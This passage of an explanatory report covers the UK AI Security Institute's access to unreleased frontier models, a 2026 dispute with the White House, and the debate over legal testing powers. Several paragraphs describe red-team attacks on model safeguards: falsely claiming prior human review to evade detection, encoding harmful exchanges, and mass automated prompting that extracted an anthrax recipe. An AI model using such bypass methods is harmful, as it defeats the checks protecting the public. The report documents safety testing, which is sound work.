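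OpenAI provided helpful-only models, switched off selected protections and let the testers read the reasoning of its internal safety monitors. It also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Towards the end of the testing, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past all the safeguards, and their attempts set off many warnings. An ordinary attacker would probably have been banned before succeeding.

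Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access for both governments' testers. They received versions of models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded, documents on how the safeguards were designed, and live scores from the filters. In one attack, they falsely told the system that a human had already reviewed the content, which could bypass detection entirely. Another attack, which encoded harmful exchanges to avoid detection, led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards.

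These are the companies' own accounts of work that reflected well on them, but UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both gave the institute "in-depth model access", including details of their safeguards and tools that they had not made public. The evidence is stronger for tests of safeguards than for tests of dangerous abilities, although Anthropic said that its helpful-only models were useful for both.

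In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its safety commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March. Among other things, they wanted Google to name the outside bodies that tested its models and say exactly when they did so. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers checked its models, including Gemini 2.5, for safety. Because testing can take place after a release, this reply did not settle whether the institute had received the model in time to test it before release.

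### The White House request of 2026

In 2026 the US government became an obstacle to access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes an executive order that set out a voluntary preview of certain models for the US government, before any other trusted partner. In June, Washington temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the institute was still able to test Mythos 5.

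Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without giving it to the institute first, although comparable US organisations had access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. The Cabinet Office said that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release that month.

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes this as the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. That conflicts with Politico's 2024 report about Claude 3. Either Politico was wrong, or Jones's claim covers only the period since regular cooperation began.

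On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reported that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day. A senior US official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official added that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model".

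Such a policy may still allow British testing before release. The institute could have tested Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra after an American review. But if a company launches a model as soon as that review ends, the institute has no time to test it first.

It is only partly clear how far the companies complied. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and that it was coordinating with the US government to expand access. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, as did OpenAI to Bloomberg. On 22 September the companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but neither company confirmed it.

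On 11 October, The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, credited lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, and wrote that the institute had regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried a more cautious Reuters report that developers could now share models without coming into conflict with the administration. Permission to share does not guarantee access, because each company still has to decide whether to share its models. Trump's representatives, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment.

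Butcher also wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models in September, and that this prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but Politico had described a request. The dates also fit poorly, because Mythos 5.1 came out on September 1 and any pre-release testing would have taken place in August. Anthropic may have received an earlier request or had its own reasons after the July incident. It has not publicly explained the decision.

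Anthropic announced its next major release in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated 9 November, 29 days after the reported reversal. If the institute had received the model on the day of the report, it would have had time for the light and standard tiers, but probably not for the elevated tier as well.

### Which conditions did companies meet?

The public record supports a partial answer for Anthropic and OpenAI.

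| Condition | What is known | What outsiders cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | Both companies provided one in 2025 | Whether the institute receives one for every major release |
| Control over safeguards | Both allowed it in 2025, and the institute ran cyber tests with safeguards off in 2026 | Whether it could switch off every safeguard |
| Fine-tuning | Neither company mentioned it in 2025 | Which models, if any, the institute could fine-tune before release |
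| Technical discussions | OpenAI's team met the institute about weekly, and Anthropic's was in daily contact in critical phases | Whether the companies shared all relevant internal results |
| Time | OpenAI's safeguard work lasted about three months | How many days the institute had before each launch |
| No logging | Neither company mentioned it in 2025 | Whether any company gave the guarantee |

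The institute has since acknowledged that it often cannot fine-tune the models it tests, so that condition remains at least partly unmet. Much less is known about Google's terms. In its reply about Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google confirmed that the institute had tested the model but did not say what kind of access the institute had.

Logging matters much more when the institute uses private questions to measure dangerous abilities than when it tests safeguards. In safeguard tests, the institute passes successful attacks to the company anyway, so that the company can fix the weakness. Even a published guarantee about logging would be hard to verify, since the prompts usually have to pass through the company's computers.

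## How did outside observers judge the institute's approach?

Few people seem to have published responses to the two 2024 documents themselves, and the clearest examples are mostly summaries. *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* (Buckley, 2024) described the February document to members of techUK, a trade association for technology companies, four days after it appeared. Buckley called periodic updates of this kind "crucial" and thought they would show companies which risks AISI was prioritising. Buckley also reported, without objecting, that AISI would keep the details of its methods confidential.

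In *Evaluating frontier AI systems*, Whittaker summarised the October post for the law firm Burges Salmon, quoting AISI's explanation that it would not certify models because the science was "too nascent" for confident assurances that a system was safe. AISI still expected outside testing to encourage companies to improve safety and to provide an independent check on their claims.

Neither writer assessed whether the tests would measure what AISI intended, perhaps partly because its most sensitive questions were confidential and outsiders could not examine them. Most of the useful criticism concerns AISI as a whole or the kind of testing it does.

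### The Ada Lovelace Institute's critique

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, published the most developed early criticism on 17 May 2024. It argued that AISI's approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance that AI systems are safe. The critique does not cover AISI's first technical results, released three days later, or the October post, released five months later.

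The Ada Lovelace Institute wrote that it had spoken to "dozens" of leading figures in AI evaluation, as well as experts on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals. It published more of the evidence that July in *Under the radar?* (2024), for which researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed 16 experts from AI developers, testing companies, universities and civil society between January and April. This is good evidence about the problems specialists saw in their field, but weaker evidence about AISI's own tests, because AISI had published little at the time beyond its summit demonstrations.

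One problem was that companies can game a test by training a model on the questions, which the researchers compared to seeing an exam paper before the exam, or by picking the tests that suit their model. AISI had some protection against both, because it chose its own tests and kept many of its questions private. In *Under the radar?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute itself suggested that governments could keep some test material confidential for this reason. The objection therefore applies more to companies' own tests than to AISI's, though it would apply more strongly to AISI's if companies logged the prompts that AISI sent to their models.

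The Ada Lovelace Institute also complained that existing methods favoured some risks over others and were especially poor at assessing effects on minority groups. This criticism became stronger in 2025, when the government told AISI not to focus on bias. Rachovitsa, in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, praised AISI's testing and its partnerships with AI companies but wrote that AISI now looked only at security risks. That overstates the change, as Meyer's report had done, but Rachovitsa was right that some social harms received less attention as a result.

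Observers also objected that the version of a model AISI tests may differ from the one people use. Small changes to a product can alter its behaviour unpredictably, and a customer who trains a model further can override its safety features. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which AISI tests one model and billions of people use products built on another. It gave no example of a company doing this on purpose, but the problem would exist even if every company acted in good faith.

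AISI largely accepted the point in October, when it said that testers should return to a model after a major update. But it was also considering more use of proxy models, which would make the problem worse. The objection is strongest for tests of safeguards, since companies may adjust safeguards until launch and afterwards. It is weaker for tests of dangerous abilities on a helpful-only model, because a late change to the safeguards does not alter the result, although further training or better tools could.

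The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that nobody can judge a model's safety in isolation, and considered this perhaps its most fundamental point. Testers know roughly how people will use a car engine or a medicine, so they can study it in realistic conditions. But developers can build many different products on a model such as GPT-4, so testing the model gives little evidence about whether any one of them is safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI to work with the regulators of particular industries, and to study tools that the government was piloting, including their effects on the staff who used them.

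AISI had never claimed to judge products, and it had refused to declare any system safe. Whether testing a model alone is enough depends on the harm. A skilled attacker who uses a model to break into a network will choose the tools and the setting, so it makes sense to test the model's full capabilities. If a welfare office uses the same model to advise claimants, a useful test has to include the office's staff, its procedures and the claimants.

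Britain still has no body clearly responsible for everyday harms like these, and better tests of frontier models would not change that. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights described AI systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and others that flag workers for discipline without reasonable cause. They found that many regulators deal with some of these harms but that no single body coordinates the work.

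### Does testing mean anything without the power to block a model?

The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that a testing regime is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers". Medicines regulators set standards of evidence and can keep a drug off the market, whereas AISI could only report what it found. People interviewed for *Under the radar?* said evaluations did not always meaningfully change companies' practices or release decisions.

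The argument is too strong if taken literally, because OpenAI and Anthropic both strengthened their safeguards in 2025 after AISI broke through them, even though AISI had no power to stop a release. A narrower version is still correct, because AISI has no legal means of changing the outcome if a company rejects a finding or does not share its model in the first place.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* ranked possible uses of evaluations by how workable they were at the time. Exploring risks to inform policy came first, investigating a particular model or company second, and licensing models before release last. This ranking also weakened the Ada Lovelace Institute's own case for approval powers, since it is hard to see how a regulator could approve a model as safe using tests that cannot establish safety.

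But a regulator could still use such tests to stop a release, because a dangerous ability that testers find is real even if they miss others. The 2024 tests were therefore a better basis for letting a regulator block particular models than for requiring every model to have a licence.

### Parliament's view in 2024

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concentrated on access to models in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, published on 28 May 2024. According to Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, the committee reported that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing, which was meant to be a focus of its work. The committee called on the next government to name any developer that had refused, and regarded a refusal as a breach of the agreement made at Bletchley.

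The committee's chair, Greg Clark, said that the summit had produced "an agreement that developers would submit new models", according to a notice carried by WiredGov, which republishes official announcements. His description is firmer than the summit's own statement on testing. The difference matters because the committee's remedy was to name companies, which is fair only if it is clear what each company promised. By that standard, the case for naming OpenAI and Anthropic was stronger than the case for naming Meta.

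Naming companies would at least have put pressure on them without a new law. AISI would have found it awkward to name them itself, since it relied on their goodwill. According to SCL, an association for technology lawyers, a House of Lords committee called for a stronger measure, mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, even though it considered fears about threats to human existence exaggerated.

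### Praise and secrecy in 2026

By 2026, few outsiders doubted AISI's technical ability. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes four AISI experts trying to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. The chatbot refused at first, but it produced a detailed recipe after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts. AISI's testers had also got hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

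The New York Times reported that security experts had widely cited AISI's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, and that other governments were treating AISI as a model for their own institutes. Xander Davies, who leads AISI's red team, said companies try to fix the problems it finds and then report back.

The article also says that AISI's researchers received no information about how companies train their leading models, which it describes as a serious limit. Two years earlier, the Ada Lovelace Institute had criticised the lack of access to training data, arguing that without this data testers would struggle to tell whether a model might have unforeseen dangerous abilities. AISI's access had improved a great deal since then, but apparently still didn't include information about training.

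AISI also recruits from the industry it tests, which brings expertise but could weaken its independence. The New York Times reported that its chair, Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest.

An article from the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, was more enthusiastic and described AISI as "out ahead" of other government efforts. Its author was a Google Public Policy Fellow at CEPA, and AISI tests Google's models. This connection is a reason to check the article's claims against other accounts, though it does not make the praise wrong.

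According to CEPA, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in GPT-5 that would have allowed users to develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before release. But according to OpenAI, AISI's testers could still get past all the safeguards towards the end of the work, so fixing the reported vulnerabilities does not show that none remained.

The New York Times and CEPA contradict each other on how much AISI publishes. The New York Times reported that AISI keeps a lot of its research private and shares it only with certain government agencies and companies. CEPA claimed that AISI publishes its methods and findings on Inspect rather than keeping them proprietary. The New York Times is more accurate, because AISI has made Inspect's code public but not its most sensitive questions or all of its results.

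CEPA acknowledged that AISI cannot impose decisions on companies or governments and does not cover every threat. It also quoted Herbie Bradley, who helped set up AISI, as calling its partnership with the US government "very robust". That description is hard to reconcile with September 2026, when the White House asked companies to hold back new models from AISI.

### The case for legal powers

When the Ada Lovelace Institute returned to the subject in July 2026, it now credited AISI with world-class technical capacity, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It mainly objected that AISI still relied on voluntary cooperation and that its work was not connected to regulatory action, so Britain could identify a risk but not prevent the harm. It called for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models for testing,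 set conditions for their release and intervene when someone identified harm. In 2024 it had wanted AISI itself to have some of these powers.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reached a similar conclusion in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. They had heard from AISI, government officials, four AI companies, and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or disclosure of incidents, and that nothing ensures action when AISI and a company disagree about safety.

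The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety, several of which had been left unresolved in 2024. It found that Britain lacked statutory powers to obtain models, defined thresholds for unacceptable risk, and independent verification of safety claims. In October 2024, AISI had presented such verification as one of the main benefits of outside testing. Two years later, it could still check a company's claims about an unreleased model only if the company gave it access.

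The committee wanted targeted regulation, an international convention and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. Ministers had not ruled out legislation. Narayan (2026), the AI minister, told the committee in a letter of 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the government went further in mid-October by proposing a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill giving it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms.

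### The case for voluntary cooperation

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI the closest access it is known to have had, though no law required them to. A law could force a company to hand over a model, but it could not easily make engineers volunteer their views on its weak points. If a bad result could lead to a ban, a company's lawyers would probably want to control what its engineers told the testers.

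In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, supports a narrow law on frontier AI but argues that AISI should not become a regulator, because this would threaten its status as a trusted technical body. ControlAI, a campaign group, has instead proposed making AISI an independent regulator with the authority to enforce safety standards.

A separate regulator, with AISI as its technical adviser, might preserve some of that trust. But the regulator would need AISI's findings to act, and companies would know this when deciding how much to tell AISI.

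Britain also has limited power over the companies concerned. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted that firms based in the United States and China develop most of the leading models. The Ada Lovelace Institute suggested in 2024 that the UK could make access a condition of doing business there, in a market of nearly 70 million people. That would give the government some leverage, but a company could launch late in Britain or not at all, and criminals could still use a model released elsewhere to attack British targets. A British law would not necessarily have prevented the dispute of September 2026 either, because OpenAI and Anthropic would still have faced a request from their own government alongside their legal duty in Britain.

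These are good arguments for keeping companies' cooperation, but they do not show that cooperation is enough. A company has the strongest reason to refuse a test when it is rushing to launch or expects a bad result, which is also when an independent test would be most valuable. A power to compel access could help even if the government rarely used it, since companies would negotiate knowing it existed. But enforcement would be expensive. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated in 2024 that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year, and said that AI companies might have to contribute through fees or levies.

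### Relying less on early access

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, concluded from the dispute with Washington that AISI, though "highly effective", could no longer take early access for granted and should develop work that did not depend on it. They put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the press report of the White House's request and the report of its reversal. The disruption may have been longer, since Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 by then.

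Cavanaugh and Camilleri wanted AISI to help build a British industry of private testing firms. Inspect could become the industry's standard software, and AISI could help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure such as power and water. The UK's national accreditation body would then certify firms that met those requirements. They also proposed research with ARIA, the government's agency for ambitious science projects, on subjects such as identifying AI agents and tracing their actions. They acknowledged that the industry role would need a political decision to widen AISI's mandate, and warned against overstretching its technical staff.

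Much of this work could continue during another dispute over access. AISI can also test models after their public release, as it did for its first technical results in 2024, but that is too late for a dangerous model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies. Private firms would also struggle to obtain unreleased models. They would have less standing than a government body and might lack its secret information about threats.
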